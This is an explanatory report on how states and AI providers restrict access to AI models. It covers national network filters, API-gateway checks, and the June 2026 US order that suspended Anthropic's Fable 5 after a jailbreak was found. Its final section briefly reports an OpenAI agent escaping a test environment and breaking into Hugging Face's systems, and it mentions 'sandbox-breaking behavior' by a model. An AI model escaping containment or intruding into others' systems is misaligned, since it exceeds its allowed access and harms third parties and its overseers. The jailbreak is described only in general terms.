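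Indonesia restored access to Grok on 1 February, after three weeks, once X had promised to comply better with the country's laws, as The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports. The ministry called X's written plans "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to Antara News' *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Malaysia lifted its restriction after X told the regulator at a meeting that it had put the necessary safeguards in place, as The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* reports. The blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but European governments were condemning Grok at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the blocks contributed.

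### China's block on foreign AI services

China is the clearest case of central filtering applied to AI. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require the national Internet regulator to arrange "technical measures" against foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. The state can apply these measures nationwide through the Great Firewall.

Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Russia and North Korea among the countries that had banned ChatGPT before Italy did. But OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, so a Chinese user without a VPN faces both the state's filter and OpenAI's refusal. One VPN can get past both, which makes it very difficult to tell how much use the filter prevents by itself.

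Kreitmeir and Raschky cite two older studies of how people in China respond to censorship. In one, more people took up circumvention tools after the state suddenly blocked Instagram. In the other, researchers gave Chinese Internet users such tools, but access alone did not lead them to seek out more uncensored information. People seem to evade a block mostly when it takes away something they already use. ChatGPT was never openly available in China, and Chinese companies offer capable chatbots of their own, so China's filter probably meets less resistance than Italy's ban did.

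### Whether a central filter would have done better

| Block | Authority | Where it took effect | Duration | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | At OpenAI | About four weeks | VPNs; Copilot |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Data protection authority | In the app stores | No end date | Website; apps already installed |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Communications ministry | Apparently at ISPs' DNS servers | Three weeks | Grok inside X; other DNS servers; VPNs |
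| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications regulator | Apparently at ISPs' DNS servers | At least eight days | Other DNS servers; VPNs |
| ChatGPT, China | Internet regulator | At the national filter and at OpenAI | Since before April 2023 | VPNs |

A central filter would have added almost nothing to Italy's 2023 ban. OpenAI blocked Italian users regardless of their ISP, and a VPN that got past OpenAI's check would also have got past a filter that did not block VPNs.

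A central filter would have made the most difference against DeepSeek, whose website nobody was blocking. But ordinary orders to ISPs would have had most of the same effect, and Italy had no law that let the Garante issue them. Italian networks also connect to the rest of Europe at many points, so a central filter would have needed far more sites than the four in Pakistan. Italy does have a fast central system for ordering ISPs to block pirated football streams, and in October 2024 a mistaken entry in it cut users off from Google Drive for several hours.

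A central filter would have closed the DNS loophole in Indonesia's block on Grok, but people could still have used Grok inside X, which was the larger loophole. Suppose that 30 per cent of the targeted use went through the separate Grok service and 70 per cent took place inside X (invented figures). If the ISPs' blocks stopped 80 per cent of the use of the separate service, they stopped 24 per cent of the total. A central filter that stopped 90 per cent of the use of that service would have raised the total to only 27 per cent. To stop much more, Indonesia would have had to block X for everyone or get X to switch Grok off for Indonesian users.

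An employer can restrict access more effectively than any of these states because it controls the computers as well as the network. On 26 October 2026, Sweden's Government Offices, which house the ministries, blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers over information security concerns, according to InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026). Staff may still use Microsoft's Copilot. Some can also use ChatGPT and Claude, but only through an internal platform called Intric, where the employer can decide who gets access instead of blocking everyone.

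## What an AI provider's gateway can check that an Internet exchange cannot

Encryption hides an AI request from a filter in Pakistan, but it ends at the provider's API gateway, where the provider can read the request. A state that can give orders to the provider can therefore make much narrower rules than one that can give orders only to networks.

### From the API key to the answer

Take the software firm in Lahore again, whose program sends customers' letters to a model abroad for translation. Each request contains the firm's API key, the name of a model and a letter. A provider makes some of its checks when a customer signs up and others on every request, and the order varies, but these are the main steps:

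1. Key: the gateway looks up the API key and refuses the request if the key is unknown, expired or cancelled. A regulator could require keys to expire after a set time, so that a stolen or resold key soon stops working.
2. Account: the key leads to the organisation that owns it. A regulator could order the provider to close particular accounts, or require a know-your-customer check before it opens one.
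3. Payment record: the account usually has a card or an invoice address attached. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has a list of supported billing locations and tells customers to make sure that a card's billing address matches its country of origin. A regulator could forbid payments from listed countries or banks.
4. Apparent location: the gateway receives the IP address of the machine that sent the request. If the Lahore firm runs its program on a rented server in Frankfurt, the request seems to come from Germany. A regulator could require geoblocking.
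5. Model permission: the gateway compares the model named in the request with the models open to that account. A regulator could reserve the most capable model for approved customers and leave older ones open to everybody.
6. Content checks: programs called classifiers read the letter and estimate whether it concerns a forbidden subject. A regulator could specify the subjects.
7. Logging: the provider stores some record of the request, at least for billing and often for safety reviews. A regulator could set how long the provider keeps it and who may demand a copy.
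8. Answer: the model composes the translation, and classifiers can check that as well. A regulator could require checks on answers, or require the computing to take place in a certain country. Anthropic already sells processing in the United States only, at 10 per cent above the normal price, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Location is the only item on this list that an exchange operator can determine more reliably than the provider. A request that leaves through a cable station in Karachi almost certainly comes from a network in Pakistan, even if a VPN makes it appear to the provider to come from Germany. But the VPN also prevents the operator in Karachi from seeing that the request is for an AI model.

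### The two kinds of chokepoint compared

| | Central filter in Pakistan | AI provider's API gateway |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | IP addresses, usually the site's name, and the size and timing of packets | The whole request and the whole answer |
| Whom it can identify | The phone or line, and often a named subscriber through SIM records | The account holder, but often not the people who use the account holder's app |
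| Smallest thing it can refuse | Usually a whole site, if the site is encrypted | One account, one model or one question |
| Who operates it | The PTA, on telecom companies' premises | The AI company or a cloud company |
| Whose law binds it | Pakistan's | Mainly that of the operator's home country |
| How many there are | Four known sites in 2023 | At least one per provider, and more where cloud companies also run the model |
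| What a mistake can break | Any site, or every connection that passes through the faulty equipment | Access for the provider's customers, possibly worldwide |
| What it can record | Sites visited, with phone and SIM numbers | Requests and answers, with account and payment details |

The API gateway is far more precise than the filter in Pakistan, but it handles only its own provider's customers. The filter can apply one rule to requests for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and every other provider abroad. If OpenAI closes an account, Anthropic's gateway has no record of it and will serve the same person. Each provider has central control over its own models, but each has to enforce a rule about AI models in general separately, as Pakistan's ISPs did when the country relied on them for blocking.

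The formula for provider-by-provider coverage therefore applies again, with AI companies in place of ISPs. In an invented example, suppose two AI companies account for 80 per cent of the use that a state wants to stop and enforce its rule perfectly, while a third ignores it. Coverage starts at 80 per cent but falls to 40 per cent if half of the refused use moves to the third company. Opening an account with another AI company can take minutes, so switching is easier than changing ISPs, though users lose something if the third company's model is weaker.

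The API gateway is also usually subject to another country's law, so a regulator has little influence over a provider that doesn't want to do business in the regulator's country, as Italy found with DeepSeek. The United States can give orders to American providers but not to Chinese ones.

When an ISP blocks a website that someone else runs, the site stays online and users may still reach it by another route. An AI provider produces the answers itself, so a user whose account it blocks needs another account, perhaps through a reseller, or a different model. Blocking users only by their apparent location is weaker, because they can get around it with a VPN.

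A wrong rule at Pakistan's gateways mostly affects people in Pakistan, although the 2008 YouTube error spread abroad. A wrong or overly broad rule at a provider's API gateway can affect customers in every country at once. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after a US order to bar foreign nationals from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*).

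### How accurate the content checks are

Claude Fable is Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the first version in June, reports that the model's content checks were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, even though the company had tuned them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests.

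Biologists had more trouble, and in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms. It still refused work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help somebody make a weapon, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Fable 5.2 reduced blocks again, by 55 per cent in early tests. Anthropic said the safeguards were as strong as before, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). If so, more than half of the requests that the old checks blocked in those tests had not needed blocking.

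This is also overblocking, but on a much smaller scale than Pakistan's block on all of Blogspot. A toxicologist whose question Fable refuses can still use Fable to write a grant application, and may get an answer to the question from a weaker model. In most of Anthropic's own applications, a request flagged for cybersecurity goes to Claude Opus 4.8 and one flagged for biology goes to Claude Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. A network filter could slow a connection instead of cutting it, but it could not substitute an answer from a weaker model.

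Such checks require the provider to read every request and answer. By default, Anthropic keeps requests to its Fable models and the answers to them for 30 days for safety monitoring. A state with legal access to these records could learn what a person asked, while Pakistani ISPs' session logs could show only that the person had contacted the provider. Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run the automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's storage.

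### One model, several sales channels

The same model is often available from several companies, so a rule applied at the gateway of the model's developer may not cover every buyer. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through its own apps and API and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google's platform has one version that Anthropic manages and one that Google manages. Software developers can also get models through intermediaries that offer many companies' models, and the public uses models inside other companies' products.

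| Channel | Who has the direct relationship with the user | How the developer's rule reaches the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The developer | The developer changes its own checks |
| Cloud company | The cloud company, and sometimes the developer too | Contract terms, linked accounts and shared records |
| Intermediary that resells access with permission | The intermediary | Conditions for approval |
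| App with the model built in | The app's maker | The terms of the app maker's account |

AI providers usually use contracts to extend their access rules to cloud platforms. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud allowed use only in the countries and regions that Anthropic supported. Google decides where to sell its own Gemini models and publishes a list of those regions, but it also sells Claude to customers who have to follow Anthropic's list.

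A contract does not give Anthropic any information about the customer, so for its strictest rules the company asks cloud customers to link their cloud account to an Anthropic account. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which describes its approval scheme for security professionals, an Amazon customer has to enter a 12-digit account number and set up a role in the account for Anthropic's verification. A customer of Google's Agent Platform also has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each model and location.

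Even so, the scheme is not equally available everywhere. Anthropic requires human review of requests flagged by automated checks by default, and Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support it. For now, only Bedrock customers exempt from data retention can take part. A regulator who ordered an AI provider to review suspicious requests would face the same problem, because the provider can't review requests that a cloud company's system doesn't pass on.

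A model provider has even less information about developers who use its models through an intermediary. Netlify's *GPT-6 Astra now available in AI Gateway and Agent Runners* advertises an OpenAI model to developers with no API key required. Netlify, a web-hosting company, has to make the request on the developer's behalf, so OpenAI may know only that it came from Netlify. Netlify's "AI Gateway" is an intermediary's relay, not the model provider's own API gateway.

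OpenAI has begun to regulate such companies. Since 20 November 2026, it has required anyone who gives others direct access to its models to get its approval, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). The requirement covers AI gateways and routers, which pass each request to one of several models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that a company that only builds a model into its own app's features doesn't need approval. The Lahore firm could therefore offer its translation service without approval, but it could not offer a service that let customers send the model whatever they liked.

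Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) lists three conditions an intermediary has to meet for approval: maintain safeguards that match OpenAI's, investigate possible violations and act on them, and help enforce bans across platforms, so that a user banned from one approved service can't move to the next. This would make up for part of what OpenAI can't see. Huxiu reports that one intermediary, b.ai, has more than two million users and lets people log in with a blockchain wallet and pay anonymously. A service that doesn't know who its users are can't reliably keep a banned user out, and Huxiu expected b.ai to have to redesign its service or give up OpenAI's models.

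The condition on bans also adds a little central control to the provider-by-provider system, but only among sellers of OpenAI's models. It doesn't require OpenAI to tell Anthropic or Google whom it has banned.

### Rules on location and ownership

OpenAI and Anthropic both decide whom to serve partly by country. OpenAI lists the countries and territories where it supports its API and warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use the API or offer access to it anywhere else. Pakistan is on the list, but China, Russia and Iran are not. The warning about offering access matters because a company in Singapore could otherwise resell its access in China while appearing to be an ordinary customer in a supported country.

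Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred companies controlled by owners from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The bar includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who specialises in the AI industry, said this was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

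Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may be unable to resist. Such companies could also use Claude to improve their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Both arguments are plausible for a large technology group, but weaker for a Chinese-owned hotel in Spain that wants help with its letters. The bar covers both companies, so it too overblocks if the aim is to prevent military use and distillation.

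Ownership is much harder to check than location because nothing in a request reveals it. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Dubai. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shanghai company 36 per cent of the Dubai firm, below the threshold. But the Shanghai company controls the firm through the holding company, so the broader wording about control would probably exclude the firm anyway. Anthropic could learn who controls the firm from company registers or the firm's own declarations, but the firm's requests would look like those of any other customer in Dubai.

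In October 2026 Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules from 12 November and pointed customers to a separate Supported Regions Policy. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), that policy excludes organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. The 2025 example mentioned only companies as owners, not people. Anthropic called the change a clarification.

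The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that Anthropic had tightened its rules, and that organisations under Russian control would lose access to the Claude app, the API and the models on cloud platforms. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) replied that the rule had been in place since the previous year. Meduza seems to be right about the substance, since the 2025 text already covered any company controlled by owners in an unsupported country. But since so many people took the rule for a new one after fourteen months, Anthropic had probably not enforced it very visibly against Russian-owned firms.

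### What an identity document adds

Anthropic began asking some consumers for a government identity document and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the request can appear when a user tries to use certain features or during routine account checks. The user must show a passport, driving licence or identity card to a camera, and Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital documents. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system, for example when a user appeals against a ban.

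Anthropic verifies the identity of only some users, while Pakistan's mobile operators verify every SIM buyer. But Anthropic can link a verified identity to the text of that person's requests.

Anthropic's rule for individuals concerns where they are, but a passport shows nationality, not residence. A Russian who lives in Berlin should therefore be eligible. However, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that users complained in October on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes mixed reports from people with Chinese passports, some of whom could still use Claude after verification.

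These complaints don't show whether Anthropic used nationality as a criterion. Its help page lists "account creation from an unsupported location" as one possible reason for a ban after verification, so some of these users may have been banned because they opened their accounts in Russia or China, either before they moved or while visiting. People who lost their accounts are also more likely to post about it than people who passed verification. The mixed reports from Chinese users suggest that a Chinese passport alone did not trigger an automatic ban.

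### Models for approved customers only

A provider can also leave an account open but restrict the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The two differ in the safeguards and permissions around the model, which only the companies that run it can change, whereas Pakistan's filter could at most block both together.

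The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, each of which relaxes the cybersecurity checks further:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems, developing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
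| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant must show a photo identity document. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number, and evidence of its work for the higher tiers. A small testing firm, for example, may need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference. Every tier forbids some acts, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval doesn't affect the biology checks, for which Anthropic runs a separate programme.

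A customer has to divide its account into workspaces, and the extra permissions apply only to API traffic from workspaces that meet the programme's requirements. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts only API keys that expire within seven days. After that it will accept no keys. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn keys off. In place of keys, the customer's software will prove its identity through the customer's own systems to get short-lived credentials, which a thief would have much less time to use. If an organisation in either of the higher tiers exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it removes the excess users.

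Anthropic also limits what approved customers can pass on. A security firm may apply to use the model on a client's behalf if its own staff review the results and the client never sends requests to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own requests. This is stricter than OpenAI's general rule for intermediaries, which allows direct access after approval but also applies to ordinary models. Anthropic's rule covers only a small group of unusually dangerous abilities.

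OpenAI has a similar scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. George Liu, a blogger who had enrolled in it, compares the two programmes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. Both companies make a capable model widely available with restrictions and relax those restrictions for customers they have vetted.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier of its scheme, in collaboration with the US government, so officials help decide which organisations may use its model to attack a power grid in a test. The scheme works somewhat like licensing, with Anthropic as the licensing authority. But a Pakistani ISP gets thirty days to explain itself, while Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

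## The June 2026 US order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both, and Fable did not return until 1 July. This is the closest test so far of a state restricting a leading AI model through its provider. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality (Gordon 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*).

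### From a test at Amazon to a shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with different safeguards. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found a way to prompt it that got past its safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday 11 June (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

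The two sides disagree about what happened on the Friday. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said Anthropic got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

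The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter arrived. It also affected people who bought the models from other companies. LBC reports that Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### The letter and the rule on deemed exports

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses these notices to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that they take effect immediately, without public consultation, and that BIS had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under the letter, Anthropic had to apply, "until further notice", for an individual licence before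 giving any foreign national access, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia.

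He did not say in the letter what the danger was. Anthropic learned from officials that their concern was the jailbreak. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, any release of controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a Pakistani colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Pakistan. Lutnick applied the rule to the use of an AI model, so his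 order covered a British company in London, a Pakistani student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

### Why Anthropic cut off Americans too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A customer's IP address and billing address give the gateway some sign of location, though they can mislead, but nothing in a request indicates nationality. A Canadian nurse in Ohio has an Ohio IP address and probably an American bank card, while an American on holiday in Lisbon looks foreign. Even a passport would not always show whether someone is a foreign person under the rule, because a Pakistani citizen with a US green card is not. Anthropic was also checking the documents of only some consumers.

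Business accounts are even harder, because an API key identifies the company, not the employee using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes data to the model. If a Texas hospital had built Fable into its scheduling software, the hospital would have had to check every user's nationality, and Anthropic would have had to trust the result.

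OpenAI could comply with Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT by geoblocking one country. Anthropic could have geoblocked the rest of the world, but foreign nationals in the United States would still have had access. Suppose a model has 1,000 users. Of these, 600 are abroad, including 10 Americans, and 400 are in the United States, including 30 foreign nationals (all invented figures). The order would then target 620 people:

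| Response | Targeted users stopped | Permitted users cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Geoblock everywhere outside the United States | 590 of 620 | 10 of 380 |
| Shut the model down | 620 of 620 | 380 of 380 |

Leaving VPNs aside, geoblocking stops 95 per cent of targeted users and wrongly cuts off 10 people. Stopping the last 30 targeted users means cutting off 370 more people who were allowed to use the model. A company that risks criminal penalties has good reason to cut them off anyway. Pakistan's 2006 block on Blogspot had a similar cause, since the state also could not block selectively.

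The shutdown was also unusually hard to evade. A VPN only helps if the service still works somewhere, and a reseller needs a working account, so neither could get a customer to Fable after 10 p.m. on 12 June. Nobody could have downloaded a copy beforehand, because Anthropic does not publish the model's files. The shutdown therefore covered close to 100 per cent of access to the two models, although no one seems to have published a measurement.

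The order probably covered much less of the danger that worried the government. Anthropic later tested other models on the software vulnerabilities Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The order applied to none of these models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they concern only what was in Amazon's report, not everything a jailbroken Fable might do.

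### The terms of the return

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Axios reports in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The listed organisations were American and operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This version of the rule was much easier to enforce, because a provider can check whether an account belongs to a listed organisation without knowing each employee's nationality.

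On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

Anthropic published fuller commitments to let government evaluators test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. With the government's help, it had already trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

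To avoid another argument over how serious a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily other people could find the technique

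None of the published terms required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The government first restricted who could use the model, then settled for restricting what the model would answer, which a provider's gateway can enforce much better. It also kept some informal control over who could be a customer. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos.

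### Was the order justified?

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes the government's side, which White House adviser David Sacks gave in a post on X. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration considered the evidence sufficient.

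Anthropic itself had argued that models of the Mythos class were too dangerous for general release. If Fable's safeguards failed, the public would have the abilities of those models. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not exceed the level Mythos had set.

Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told the administration that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic told them that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

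Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It also argued that no provider can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. The government had known about the launch in advance. Anthropic says it had explicit approval to release Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

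Outsiders cannot fully judge the dispute because the government has not published its technical evidence. But the settlement favours Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, because a classifier aimed at one technique would not have made Fable safe if the model had been too dangerous for the public in general. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

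Besides the classifier, the government got a promise of testing before release, which may have mattered more to it. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for showing new models to the government. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow that process. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

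A letter to Anthropic could restrict only Anthropic's models, but the threat of a similar letter might lead other companies to restrict theirs. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June a second developer announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models to a small group of trusted partners first. The developer agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

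In its statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was set out in law, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Four members of the House, two from each party, also pressed for clearer rules in a letter to Lutnick of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted.

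### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's legal authority plausible but unsettled. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees who handle them. The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are "technology", because they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled tools for cyberattacks. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers, which was in dispute.

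*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who uses Fable sees only its answers. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation to acquire some of Fable's abilities from its answers alone. The essay responds by pointing to the deemed-export rule's exclusion of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code still does not count as a release, a conversation with a model should not count as one just because distillation is possible.

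BIS's past advice is also a problem for the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown says companies have relied widely on those opinions.

Section 744.22 looks like an especially weak legal basis for the order. It concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but Lutnick used it to impose restrictions that covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, since courts have treated published code as speech.

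The four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before the government identifies a technology as "emerging". Kessler said in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because "is informed" letters do not necessarily follow the same process as licences. His answer explains how BIS normally handles such letters, but it does not settle whether section 4817 required more in this case.

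Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a judge to consider the arguments.

### Allied governments

The order made no exception for allies. The British government asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos through Glasswing and lost it without notice.

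Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said the ban showed how over-reliance on certain models leaves countries vulnerable, The Edge Singapore reports. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the implications for users in the EU, according to *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the United States saw Europe "as an enemy". Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

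Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Washington did not deliberately use a "kill switch" against Europe. He says the order may have been a reasonable or an excessive response to a security problem, but it was not aimed at allies. He is probably right about the motive, since the restriction covered every foreign country and also affected Americans. Philippe's warning holds whatever the motive, because a British hospital that depends on an American model still loses access to it. Some customers began to consider open-weight models for this reason.

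### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

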